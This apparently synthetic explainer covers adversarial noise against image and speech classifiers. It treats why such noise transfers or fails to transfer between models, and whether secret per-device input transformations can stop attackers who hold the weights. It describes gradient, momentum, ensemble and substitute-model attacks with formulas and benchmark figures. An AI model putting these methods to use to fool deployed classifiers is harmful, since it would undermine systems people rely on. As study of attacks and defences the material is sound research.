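# Why adversarial noise often fails to transfer between models, and whether secret per-device transformations can exploit this

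## Adversarial noise and what an attacker may know

Adversarial noise is a small change to an input, chosen so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. In the usual example, an image classifier correctly labels a photograph of a panda, but labels it a gibbon after someone shifts each pixel by an amount too small to see. Random changes of that size rarely cause errors. Adversarial noise works because the attacker uses a model to compute how to change each pixel.

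An attacker optimises the noise on a source model to fool a target model. The two can be the same, but often the attacker has no access to the target, so they use a similar model and hope that the noise transfers, meaning that it also fools the target. Noise sometimes transfers but often does not, which has suggested a defence. A manufacturer could put a secret transformation of the input in front of the model on each device, so that every device becomes a slightly different target. The open question is whether this secret stops an attacker who already has the model's weights.

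Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that deep networks misclassify imperceptibly altered images, and that the same images often fool a second network trained separately. Attacks on simpler classifiers, known as *evasion*, have a longer history. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017, first released in 2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, developed gradient attacks on malware detectors, both for an attacker who has the classifier and for one who can only train a substitute on similar data. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still credits Szegedy and colleagues with the first empirical observation of adversarial noise. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used transfer to fool classifiers hosted by MetaMind,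 Amazon and Google while seeing only the labels they returned. In the experiments of *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), neural networks and logistic regressions could both serve as substitutes for every other kind of classifier except decision trees.

### The attack as a search

A classifier is a function $f(x;\theta)$. The input $x$ is a list of numbers (for an image, the pixel values), $\theta$ holds the parameters, or weights, that training has set, and the output is a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the model's answer. Training also needs a loss $L(\theta,x,y)$, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label $y$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to bring the loss down over many examples. The attack turns this round: $\theta$ stays fixed, and the attacker adjusts one input to push the loss up. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov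 and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the task is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

where $\delta$ is the noise and $\varepsilon$ its size limit. The subscript $\infty$ means that no single pixel may move by more than $\varepsilon$. On small colour photographs Mądry and colleagues allow 8 levels out of 255, about 3% of the range. Other papers limit the average change over all pixels instead, so two values of $\varepsilon$ from two papers may not be comparable.

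The attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, to search well for adversarial noise. It has one entry per pixel, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that pixel's value increases. Backpropagation, which training uses to compute gradients for the weights, also computes this gradient in a single pass. It requires the model's weights, which is why stolen weights are so useful to an attacker.

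Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the cheapest use of this gradient, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Every pixel moves by the full $\varepsilon$, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. A linear model illustrates why such a crude step can work. It multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results, so shifting every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the total by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. This effect grows with $n$ even though $\varepsilon$ stays fixed, so thousands of invisible changes to an image can add up to a large change in the output. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.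 On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, one step with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) made a network misclassify 89.4% of the images.

Real networks do bend, however, and a single long step can miss. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, took many short steps, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping the result back inside the limit. With a random starting point added, this is the form of projected gradient descent (PGD) that Mądry and colleagues used:

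$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step length, and $\Pi$ moves any pixel that has changed too much from the original image to the nearest permitted value. (The method increases the loss, but is called "descent" because this is the same as minimising the negative loss.) When Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points per image, the final losses clustered tightly, although separate runs ended far apart, in directions nearly at right angles to one another. So a model has very many perturbations that are about equally bad for it, and the attacker finds one of them. The formula does not require that this perturbation also work on another model.

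The formula describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model gives any wrong output. A targeted attack seeks one chosen wrong output $t$, so the attacker lowers $L(\theta,x+\delta,t)$ instead of raising the loss on the true label. Kurakin and colleagues noted that on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with many similar classes, an untargeted attack may only make the model mistake one breed of sled dog for another. They therefore targeted the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability, which produces errors such as labelling a dog as an aeroplane.

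### How to read a transfer rate

Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on unaltered inputs. Robust accuracy is its accuracy on inputs altered by a particular attack, and it is meaningless unless that attack is stated. Mądry and colleagues hardened a network by training it on adversarial images, then tested it against noise of at most 8 levels. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%. When the attacks used the network's own gradients, its accuracy was 56.1% against the single-step method, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. When seven steps of PGD were run on an independently trained copy instead, its accuracy was 64.2% if the copy had been hardened in the same way and 86.0%, almost its clean accuracy, if the copy had ordinary training. A single network can therefore have many robust accuracies, and much of the difference between them depends on which network was used to compute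 the noise.

The transfer rate is the share of adversarial inputs made on a source model that also fool the target model, but the denominator varies. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines its "fooling rate" in one place as the percentage of images that the target misclassifies, and in another as the percentage of altered images fooling the source that also fool the target. If an attacker alters 1,000 images, 500 of them fool the source, and 250 of those 500 (and no others) fool the target, the rate is 25% under the first definition and 50% under the second.

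The size of the noise affects the figure far more. Szegedy and colleagues trained three small networks on MNIST, made noise for the first, and tested it on the other two, both at its original size and enlarged. The table gives each network's error rate, with noise size measured as the average change per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Change to the test images | Network A (source) | Network B: same data, different layer sizes | Network C: same design, different data |
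|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Random noise, 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Noise made for A, about 0.06 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same noise enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise, 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The same noise patterns produced figures of 5.9% and 98%. Quoted alone, the first would suggest that noise does not transfer, and the second that it does.

The target's error rate on adversarial images also needs to be compared with its ordinary error rate. In another experiment, Szegedy and colleagues made noise for a network with two hidden layers and tested it on a heavily restricted linear classifier. The classifier got 21.1% of the images wrong with the noise and 21.2% of the same images wrong without it, so the result is not evidence of transfer.

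Whether an attack is targeted matters for a similar reason. With ten classes, an untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any of the nine wrong labels, while a targeted attack needs one particular label. As Papernot and colleagues enlarged their noise, the target model came to label most digits as 4 or 8, regardless of their original labels. An attacker can therefore have a high untargeted success rate but little control over which errors the model makes.

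### Levels of knowledge

A defence works only against particular attackers, so Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask every proposal to include a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goals include whether the attack is targeted or untargeted, and the capabilities include the limit $\varepsilon$. The attacker may know everything about the defended model, nothing about it, or something in between.

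With full white-box access, the attacker knows the target's architecture, its weights and any secrets of the defence, and runs PGD directly on the target.

The next weaker attacker has the weights and knows the defence's algorithm but lacks the key, the secret value that determines how a particular copy of the model transforms its inputs. Papers differ on what else this attacker can know or see. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) classes this case as a white-box attack and assumes that the attacker never sees the model's output under the correct key. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) describes a "gray-box" attacker, who knows the architecture and the training data and sees the output for every input. The 2020 paper's assumption is hard to maintain for a consumer product, because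 anyone who buys the device can show it pictures and see its answers.

An attacker who has no part of the target model but can download a related public one can make noise on that model, or on several at once (an ensemble attack), and rely on the noise transferring to the target. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks, reports that success depends on how closely the local models resemble the target, especially in where they draw the line between classes, and on how well the attack finds noise that generalises.

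An attacker who can only query the model submits inputs and sees the winning label, the scores of the top few classes, or the scores of all classes. Suya and colleagues give the example of a model running on the attacker's own hardware inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of the processor. The weights are hidden, but the attacker can make unlimited queries. One kind of query attack either estimates the gradient from the model's outputs or searches at random without it. When the model returns all the scores, these methods can find many untargeted adversarial images in fewer than 100 queries each.

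An attacker can also use queries to train a substitute model, a source model that imitates the target. In one attack on MetaMind's digit classifier, Papernot and colleagues drew 100 digits by hand on a laptop trackpad, used the target to label them, and trained a network on the results. They used that network's gradients to shift each digit in the direction that changed the network's output fastest, labeled the shifted digits the same way, and retrained. Each round doubled the collection, up to 6,400 images. The final substitute classified only 67.00% of test digits correctly, but the target misclassified 78.72% of the images altered using the substitute. The misclassification rate rose to 84.24% when they started from 150 MNIST digits instead. The target's accuracy on clean images was 94.97%. The noise was large, with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ on a scale from 0 to 1. When they used the same method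 against their own practice target, the rate was 22.35% at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and 85.22% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

The weakest attacker has no weights, no queries, no related model and no data like the target's. Suya and colleagues found only one attack in the literature that succeeds under these conditions, and it works by manipulating the frequencies in an image.

The levels can combine. Someone who has extracted the weights from a device usually still has the device and can also query it. This is the most worrying case for a secret transformation, because the attacker can use the weights to compute gradients and may learn something about the key from the device's answers.

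### Kerckhoffs's principle and the case for a key

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs leak through captured machines or departing employees, and a key is much quicker to replace than a whole design. Carlini and colleagues apply the same rule to defences against adversarial noise. They assume the attacker knows the algorithm, and they judge a defence by how well it withstands adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of that defence. They allow the defender a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. A fixed random vector added to the model's output fails the second condition, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

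Keyed defences do not automatically meet these conditions. In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, changing the key requires retraining the model, which is possible but hard to call easy. *Sitatapatra* (2019), which embeds keys in the network, concedes that giving each unit its own key would be impractical in a mass-market product that sells for a few dollars. It also concedes that an attacker who can observe one protected system's inputs and outputs can still make noise for that system, and claims only that this noise will not transfer to a system with a different key. *The Taboo Trap* (2018) describes a commercial use of keys in which a vendor sells differently keyed editions to the mass market and to industry, so that noise developed on the first is useless against the second.

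Secret per-device transformations are meant to exploit the way noise overfits to the model on which the attacker optimised it. A keyed transformation $g_k$ and the model behind it form a composite function, $f(g_k(x);\theta)$, which is different for each key $k$, so each copy is in effect a different model. An attacker without the key can only optimise on the wrong function, and the noise should fail on the target copy if the two functions differ in a way that stops transfer. Not every difference does. Network B in the table above shares no weights with network A and has layers of other sizes, but it still misclassified 98% of the images carrying A's enlarged noise.

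## What it means for noise to overfit a model

When noise fools the source model but not the target, the usual explanation is that it has overfitted the source. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) argues that a single gradient step "underfits" the source model because it treats a curved loss as if it were straight. Many small steps follow the curve closely, but they can overfit by carrying the image to a poor local maximum that other models are unlikely to share.

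In ordinary training, a model overfits when it does much better on its training examples than on new ones. An attacker instead keeps the model's weights fixed and fits the noise, which has about 150,000 adjustable values for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The source model is the training sample, so an attacker with only one source model has a sample of one. The other models the noise might be used against are the test set. The generalisation gap is how much better the noise works on the source model than on those other models.

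The source network may itself have overfitted its training photographs, but that is a separate matter. A network that handles new photographs perfectly well can still give rise to noise that fools no other network, because the test here is on new models and not on new images. (The two may be related. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, cite theoretical work in which source models that generalise better to new images yield more transferable noise.)

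"The noise overfits" can simply mean that the noise does more damage to the source model than to other models, which is a common finding. It can also be a diagnosis that the optimiser exploited quirks of the source model, and that the attacker could have found other noise, within the same size limit, that did less damage to the source and more to every other model. A defender should care most about the diagnosis, because an attacker can take steps to reduce overfitting.

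### An example with 100 inputs

Suppose the source model is a linear classifier with 100 inputs, each with a weight of +1 or −1. It labels an image correctly if the image's score, the weighted sum of its inputs, is positive. A clean image scores 5. The attacker can shift each input by 0.1 and always shifts it against the sign of its weight. Each shift lowers the score by 0.1, so the score falls by 10, from 5 to −5, and the label flips.

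Suppose many such models give this image a score of 5, and their weights are imperfect copies of one common pattern of signs. Each model independently agrees with the pattern on 80% of inputs. Two models have the same sign at an input if both follow the pattern there or both depart from it, which happens with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. The noise therefore lowers a second model's score at 68 inputs on average and raises it at 32. The score falls by an average of 3.6, to 1.4, which leaves the label unchanged. The number of matching signs varies between models, but the noise fools only about 5% of them.

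The attacker has copied all 100 of the source's signs, including about 20 that differ from the common pattern. The 80 shared signs lower another model's score by 4.8 on average, while the other 20 raise it by 1.2. All 100 lower the source's score, so the attacker cannot tell from its own calculation which signs will weaken the attack on other models.

More source models make the distinction possible. With three models, the attacker can use the majority sign at each input, which matches the common pattern 89.6% of the time.

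| Source models | Average change in a source model's score | Average change in a new model's score | New models fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | −3.6 | about 5% |
| 3 | −6.8 | −4.75 | about 35% |
| 5 | −6.3 | −5.3 | about 60% |
| No limit | −6 | −6 | about 87% |

With five source models, the average change exceeds 5, which is enough to flip a typical new model's label. The table has the same form as a learning curve, where performance on the sample gets worse as the sample grows, performance on new cases gets better, and the two converge.

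The attacker could also enlarge the noise. A step of 0.15 against one source's signs changes a second model's score by −5.4, which is enough to flip the label. But it changes the source's score by −15, so the ratio between the two is still 0.36 and the noise is just as overfitted. If the models agreed with the pattern on 95% of inputs rather than 80%, noise of the original size from a single source would change a new model's score by −8.1, and the attacker would need no remedy.

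### Transferability error

Yao and colleagues define a quantity for what the attacker loses by having only a sample of models. Write $L_P(\delta)$ for the average loss that noise $\delta$ causes across a whole population of models, and $L_S(\delta)$ for its average loss on the $N$ source models:

$$L_P(\delta)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,L(\theta,x+\delta,y),\qquad L_S(\delta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(\theta_i,x+\delta,y)$$

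The attacker would like to maximise $L_P$ but can only compute $L_S$. If $\delta^*$ is the permitted noise with the highest $L_P$, the transferability error of the noise that the attacker actually finds is

$$TE(\delta)=L_P(\delta^*)-L_P(\delta)$$

In the example, the loss is the fall in score. The best possible noise follows the common pattern and lowers the average score by 6. Noise from one source lowers it by 3.6, so its transferability error is 2.4. The error is 1.25 with three sources and 0.7 with five. The generalisation gap for one source is 6.4, because the noise lowers the score by 10 on its source but by only 3.6 on average across the population. This gap is larger than the transferability error because it compares the same noise on two sets of models, while transferability error compares two pieces of noise on the same population.

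An attack can have low transferability error and still fail. If the models in the example agreed with the pattern on only 50% of inputs, there would be no pattern, and no noise would have any average effect on a new model. Every piece of noise would then have a transferability error of zero. So noise can fail to transfer because it has overfitted, in which case the attacker can look for better noise, or because the models share no weakness, in which case no better noise exists. A key that only makes naive noise overfit is a much weaker defence than a key that removes the shared weakness.

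The theory of learning limits the gap between performance on a sample and on a population, and Yao and colleagues adapt it. Their starting point needs only two lines. The attacker chose $\delta$ to maximise $L_S$, so $L_S(\delta)\ge L_S(\delta^*)$, and therefore

$$TE(\delta)\le \big[L_P(\delta^*)-L_S(\delta^*)\big]+\big[L_S(\delta)-L_P(\delta)\big]\le 2\sup_{\delta}\big|L_P(\delta)-L_S(\delta)\big|$$

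If the sample average is close to the population average for every permitted noise, the attacker loses little. The full bound holds with probability at least $1-q$ over the choice of source models:

$$TE(\delta)\le 4R_N+\sqrt{\frac{18\gamma\beta^2}{N}\ln\frac{2^{2+1/\gamma}\,H_a^{1/a}}{q}}$$

Here $\beta$ is the largest possible loss, $a$ is any number above 1, and $\gamma=a/(a-1)$. $R_N$ measures how well some input can match a random pattern of high loss on some source models and low loss on others. For simple fully connected networks, Yao and colleagues show that $R_N$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{N}$ if the weights stay within fixed limits. $H_a$ measures dependence among the source models. It equals 1 when they are independent and grows as they become more similar, so ten near-copies of a network may help little more than one.

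The bound depends on some large assumptions. The loss must have a maximum, the attacker must find the best noise for the source models, and the target must come from the same population as the sources. Yao and colleagues suggest treating all accurate classifiers for a task as one population. Even if these assumptions hold, the bound is too loose to be of practical use. With independent source models, $a=2$ and $q=0.05$, the square-root term is about $13\beta$ for a single source model, although no transferability error can exceed $\beta$. The term falls below $\beta$ only at 171 models. The bound does give a reason to expect more source models, and less similar ones, to help.

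Yao and colleagues also derive a version that is closer to the everyday meaning of overfitting. It uses the mutual information $I$ between the noise and the source models, which measures how much one could learn about those particular models by studying the noise. For independent models, it simplifies to a limit of $\beta\sqrt{I/2N}$ on the average gap between $L_P$ and $L_S$. The average gap must therefore be small when the noise carries little information about its sources, but it isn't necessarily large when the noise carries a lot.

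When the defence changes the target on purpose, the doubtful assumption is that the target comes from the same population as the source models. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) rejects this assumption for ordinary models too, because an attacker may use a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, against a vision transformer, which has a different architecture and often a different style of training. The paper therefore bounds the attack's expected failure on the target by the sum of the attack's failure on the source models, the sharpness of the loss around the noise, the discrepancy between source and target models, a constant, and a sampling term. The sampling term has $K-1$ in its denominator, where $K$ is the number of source models, so the bound gives no guarantee when there is only one source.

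In the simplest version of their bound, the discrepancy is the largest difference in average loss between the source and target models, across all noise that does well on the sources. An attacker who cannot see the target cannot calculate it. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) derives an inequality of the same form, with a flatness term and a discrepancy term. Even careful optimisation on the sources leaves the discrepancy in place, and a secret transformation must enlarge the discrepancy to be useful.

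### Remedies from machine learning

If noise overfits the way a model does, the standard remedies for overfitting should improve transfer. Researchers have tried most of them, usually with this analogy in mind. The older papers used different models and settings, so the best comparison is the benchmark in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026). It tests more than one hundred attacks from the literature on 1,000 ImageNet-like images, with $\varepsilon = 16/255$ and, for untargeted attacks, ten steps.

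The table below gives success rates for some of Wang and colleagues' untargeted attacks. The source is ResNet-50, except for ensemble attacks, for which they list four convolutional sources: ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3. The last column is the average over four vision transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin), none of which was a source for these attacks.

| Attack | Success on ResNet-50 | Average success on four transformers |
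|---|---|---|
| One step | 49.2% | 16.0% |
| Repeated steps | 99.6% | 12.3% |
| Repeated steps with momentum | 99.9% | 22.8% |
| Input diversity | 98.7% | 40.5% |
| Noise in internal features (FAUG) | 95.1% | 39.6% |
| Flat region around the noise (RAP) | 99.9% | 43.1% |
| Flat region around the noise (PGN) | 98.7% | 67.3% |
| Flat region around the noise (MEF) | 99.3% | 81.6% |
| Flatter source model (AWT) | 98.6% | 74.5% |
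| Basic ensemble of four models | 99.4% | 54.4% |

The first two rows show the pattern that Dong and colleagues called overfitting. Repeated steps double the success rate on the source but lower it on the transformers. In their own ImageNet experiments, with noise made for Inception v3, taking many steps instead of one raised success on the source from 72.3% to 100.0% and lowered it on Inception v4 from 28.2% to 22.8%. Transfer fell for ten of the twelve pairs of ordinarily trained networks and rose slightly for the other two, both of which had Inception v3 as the target.

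Their remedy was momentum. The attack keeps a running total of past gradients and steps in the direction of the total:

$$g^{t+1}=\mu\,g^{t}+\frac{\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\|_1},\qquad x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g^{t+1})\big)$$

The number $\mu$ sets how much of the old total is kept at each step. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values stops any one step from dominating. A direction that appears in many successive gradients builds up in the total, while one that keeps reversing cancels out. Momentum raised the success rate against Inception v4 from 22.8% to 48.8%, and success on the source model stayed at 100.0%.

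This supports the diagnosis less than it seems to. In training, momentum mainly helps an optimiser make progress, and it is not a standard cure for overfitting. The methods' noise can also differ in size, even under the same limit $\varepsilon$. One step moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$. With ten steps of $\varepsilon/10$, a pixel moves that far only if its gradient keeps the same sign all ten times, and a pixel with six steps up and four down moves by $0.2\varepsilon$. Momentum makes the signs steadier, so more pixels probably end up near the limit. Some of the advantage of the single-step and momentum methods over plain repeated steps could come from their larger noise.

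Early stopping would be a more direct test. When a model overfits, its accuracy on new data typically rises and then falls during training, so the trainer stops near the peak. Comparing one step with ten does not test for such a peak, because the step length changes too. Yao and colleagues tracked attacks over 20 steps, using small networks as sources and a ResNet-18 as the target, on MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, and small colour photographs. Success on the target kept rising throughout. However, they used momentum and an ensemble, both of which should reduce overfitting, so a plain attack on one model might still peak and then decline. The benchmark runs targeted attacks for 300 steps, which also fits poorly with the idea that long optimisation is harmful in itself.

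### Random changes and flat regions

Randomly cropping or resizing training photographs makes them harder for a model to memorise. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) applies the same idea to noise. At each step, with probability $p$, the attack randomly resizes the current image and pads it with zeros, then computes the gradient on the altered copy. Setting $p=0$ gives the plain attack. In the paper's experiments, resizing with padding produced more transferable noise than rotation or flipping.

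Wang and colleagues built the input diversity attack on top of momentum. In the benchmark, it raised average success on the transformers from 22.8% with momentum alone to 40.5%, while success on the source fell slightly, from 99.9% to 98.7%. Gu and colleagues describe the same pattern in the original experiments, where transfer improves as $p$ rises and success on the source drops by a smaller amount. This also happens in the 100-input example when the attacker adds source models. If the method simply made the noise stronger, one would not expect success on the source to fall.

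Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, explain the gain by treating each random change as part of the model. If $T_i$ is one particular resizing, then $f(T_i(x);\theta)$ is a composite function, and averaging gradients over many $T_i$ amounts to an ensemble attack with only one set of weights:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(\theta,T_i(x+\delta),y\big)$$

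A keyed defence also applies a transformation before the model, so an attacker who averages over random transformations is already optimising against a sample of these combined functions. The noise may work on a particular device if the sample is similar enough to that device's function, which depends on the kind of transformation and how the manufacturer trained the model.

Other methods make random changes inside the network. FAUG adds random noise to the source model's intermediate features while it computes gradients. Success on ResNet-50 dropped to 95.1%, and average success on the transformers was 39.6%, nearly the same as for input diversity. An older method, Ghost Networks, creates many variants of the source model by disturbing its skip connections and applying dropout, a common remedy for overfitting that switches off random units during training. Compared with momentum, it raised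 success on three of the transformers by roughly 4 to 15 points but lowered it on Swin from 28.1% to 9.9%. Wang and colleagues attribute the generally weak results of such methods to a lack of variety among the variants.

Flatness is a different kind of remedy. Picture the loss as a landscape over all possible images, with a target model's landscape resembling the source's but shifted and distorted. Noise at the top of a narrow peak on the source may land well below the peak on the target. Noise on a broad plateau can survive the shift. RAP looks for plateaus by maximising the loss after an opponent has made the worst small additional change:

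$$\max_{\delta}\ \min_{\|n\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_n} L(\theta,x+\delta+n,y)$$

PGN instead penalises steep gradients near the noise, and MEF combines sampling of nearby points with a worst-case search. The three methods averaged 43.1%, 67.3% and 81.6% success on the transformers, and each succeeded on the source at least 98.7% of the time. Other methods flatten the source model's own loss landscape. AWT adjusts the source's weights during the attack and reached 74.5%. LGV continues to train the source at a high learning rate, collects several sets of weights, and attacks them in random order. It averaged 44.6%, but Wang and colleagues group it with the ensemble attacks, so comparing it with single-source methods is not quite fair.

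These gains are large, and the sharpness term in Zheng and colleagues' bound gives some reason to expect them. The same bound also shows why flatness cannot be enough. Noise that lies in a flat region of high loss on the source model will still fail to transfer if the target model's loss is low there.

### Ensemble attacks

The most direct way to keep noise from overfitting one model is to compute it on several. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits of several models, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities, and ran the momentum attack on the averaged output. They found this more effective than averaging the probabilities or the losses. In the benchmark, a basic ensemble of four convolutional networks raised average success on the transformers from 22.8% to 54.4%. MBA, which draws many versions of the source model from an estimated distribution over its weights, reached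 71.0%.

Yao and colleagues trained 54 small networks for each dataset, with different designs, training transformations and penalties on large weights, and used up to 18 of them in a single attack on a ResNet-18. Success rose with the number of source models on all three datasets. This agrees with the 100-input example, but a set of four or eighteen varied models is also more likely to include one that resembles the target, which would help even if averaging did nothing.

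Disagreement among the models seems to add little to the loss directly. For a squared-error loss, $L_P$ is exactly the squared error of the models' average prediction plus the variance of their predictions. Yao and colleagues found that the variance was about ten times smaller than the loss as the attack progressed, and about a hundred times smaller on the colour photographs when they varied the number of models. Diverse source models may still be useful because their quirks cancel out.

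### Where the methods stand, and how earlier papers compared them

By 2026 the best attacks had made the gap small in this setting. OPS, which combines many input transformations with random perturbations, averaged 94.8% success on the four transformers with ResNet-50 as its only source. Overfitting is more visible in targeted attacks, which try to make a model output a chosen label. One of them, which optimises noise on an image and a random crop of it together, succeeded on 100.0% of images for ResNet-50 but only 5.4% on average for the transformers. L2T, which learns which transformations to combine at each step, averaged 73.7% on the transformers but only 0.2% on a network hardened by training on adversarial images.

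Wang and colleagues found that many papers had compared their methods with weak or unsuitable alternatives. Some newer gradient methods did worse than an older one, VMI-FGSM, which averages gradients from points near the current image. AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, for example, had overall success rates of 36.3% and 39.9%, against 52.7% for VMI-FGSM. Several papers on input transformations had used only gradient methods as baselines, although input transformations often work better than gradient methods. Others had tested noise stored as decimal numbers, but a real attacker usually has to save an image file, which rounds every pixel value to a whole number. Results also depend on which pretrained weights are used, because the newer weights for the standard ResNet models come from training with stronger augmentation and are harder to fool.

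Unequal computation is another problem. An attack that averages twenty gradients per step has an advantage over one that computes a single gradient, whatever the merits of its transformations. Liu and colleagues therefore argue for comparing methods with the same number of transformed copies. The benchmark's own overall averages need care as well, because they include success on ResNet-50, the source model itself. That adds several points to methods that hardly transfer. (The averages over the transformers above avoid this, though they do not equalise computation.)

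### Less overfitting, or smoother gradients?

Better optimisation could also explain all these results, with the quirks of particular models playing little part. A network's gradient can change erratically between neighbouring images, so an optimiser that follows it may waste many of its steps. Averaging would then give a steadier direction and stronger noise, which would do more damage to every model, including the source. Wang and colleagues note that attacks whose optimisation converges faster tend to transfer better. This counts against the overfitting account, since faster convergence means a quicker fit to the source.

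The most informative evidence comes from *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026), which changed only the source model and measured the attack's success on four other ImageNet networks with 1,000 images. Applying input diversity at every step raised average success from 44.0% to 58.6% when the source was an ordinary ResNet-50, but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% when the source was hardened. With the hardened source, success fell on all four targets, by about 5 to 16 points.

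Jiang and Chen suggest that resizing always pushes the gradient off course, by a similar amount for ordinary and hardened source models, but steadies it only if it was erratic to begin with. Hardened models have steadier gradients, so resizing does similar harm with little benefit. Jiang and Chen call this only a candidate explanation. The effect also depends on the data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the ordinary source gained 3.9 points when the attack changed 40% of the inputs and almost nothing when it changed all of them. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with more classes, the effects were at most 1.5 points and did not have the expected opposite signs.

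This does not refute the overfitting account, because a remedy for overfitting can also do harm in ordinary learning. A penalty that makes a model less sensitive to its sample also pulls it away from the best fit, which makes the model worse if it was hardly overfitting to begin with. The two accounts differ on whether the attacker needs to average away variation between models (the overfitting account) or variation between neighbouring points on one model (the smoothing account). These could partly be the same variation, if the erratic part of a network's gradient is also the part that other networks do not share.

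The 100-input example at least shows that noise can overfit a model without erratic gradients. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so there is nothing to smooth, yet using five source models instead of one raises the share of new models fooled from about 5% to about 60%. Experiments are needed to tell whether deep networks behave like this, but success rates are a poor measure because once an attack fools the source on 99% of images, the rate can barely rise however much stronger the noise becomes.

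A better experiment would train perhaps twenty copies of one network from different random starting points, use some as sources and hold out the rest. For each method, the experimenter would plot the loss on the held-out copies against the loss on the sources as the attack proceeds, keeping the average change per pixel equal across methods. If a method merely makes stronger noise, its curve should follow the plain attack's curve and extend further. If it reduces overfitting, it should produce more loss on the held-out copies for the same loss on the sources.

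To test smoothing separately, the experimenter could compare two attacks that use the same number of gradients. One would average gradients over several nearby images on one copy, and the other would average them over several copies at a single image. The experimenter would adjust the spread of the nearby images until both averages were equally steady from one point to the next. If only steadiness matters, the two kinds of noise should transfer equally well. If the quirks of individual models are the obstacle, the noise from several copies should transfer better.

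## Where optimised noise fails to transfer

The experiment just described needs several copies of one network that differ only by chance. Researchers have trained such copies for speech recognition, and noise made for one copy was almost harmless to the others. This is stronger evidence of overfitting than anything from the image benchmark, because the copies share their architecture, training data and training method.

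### Speech recognisers that differ only by chance

A speech recogniser usually cuts a recording into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds, computes features of each, and uses a neural network to estimate which character each frame belongs to. A decoder then merges the characters into words. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to add noise that makes the recogniser output a chosen sentence, such as "open the door", while a person still hears the original recording.

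In *SoK: The Faults in our ASRs*, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2021) trained nine copies of DeepSpeech, an open-source speech recogniser, on the same recordings with the same settings. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a training program's random choices, such as the initial weights. Each copy took about two days to train and got about 8% of words wrong.

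They picked 98 test recordings that every copy transcribed correctly, then ran a standard gradient attack for 1,000 steps to make a source copy output one of 11 phrases. This gave them 17,243 adversarial recordings, some with quiet noise and some with louder noise that made the source more confident in the wrong phrase. None of these recordings made another copy output the chosen phrase. The phrase didn't even appear among another copy's ten most likely transcriptions. PGD did no better with roughly 240,000 further recordings. (The paper's table gives the total as 239,968 and its text as 250,000.)

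Copies trained from the same seed resisted each other's noise just as well. Graphics processors do not always carry out parallel calculations in the same order. This causes small rounding differences that grow during training, so two runs from one seed end with different weights. The seed therefore does not work like a key, since an attacker who learned it and repeated the whole training would still get a different model.

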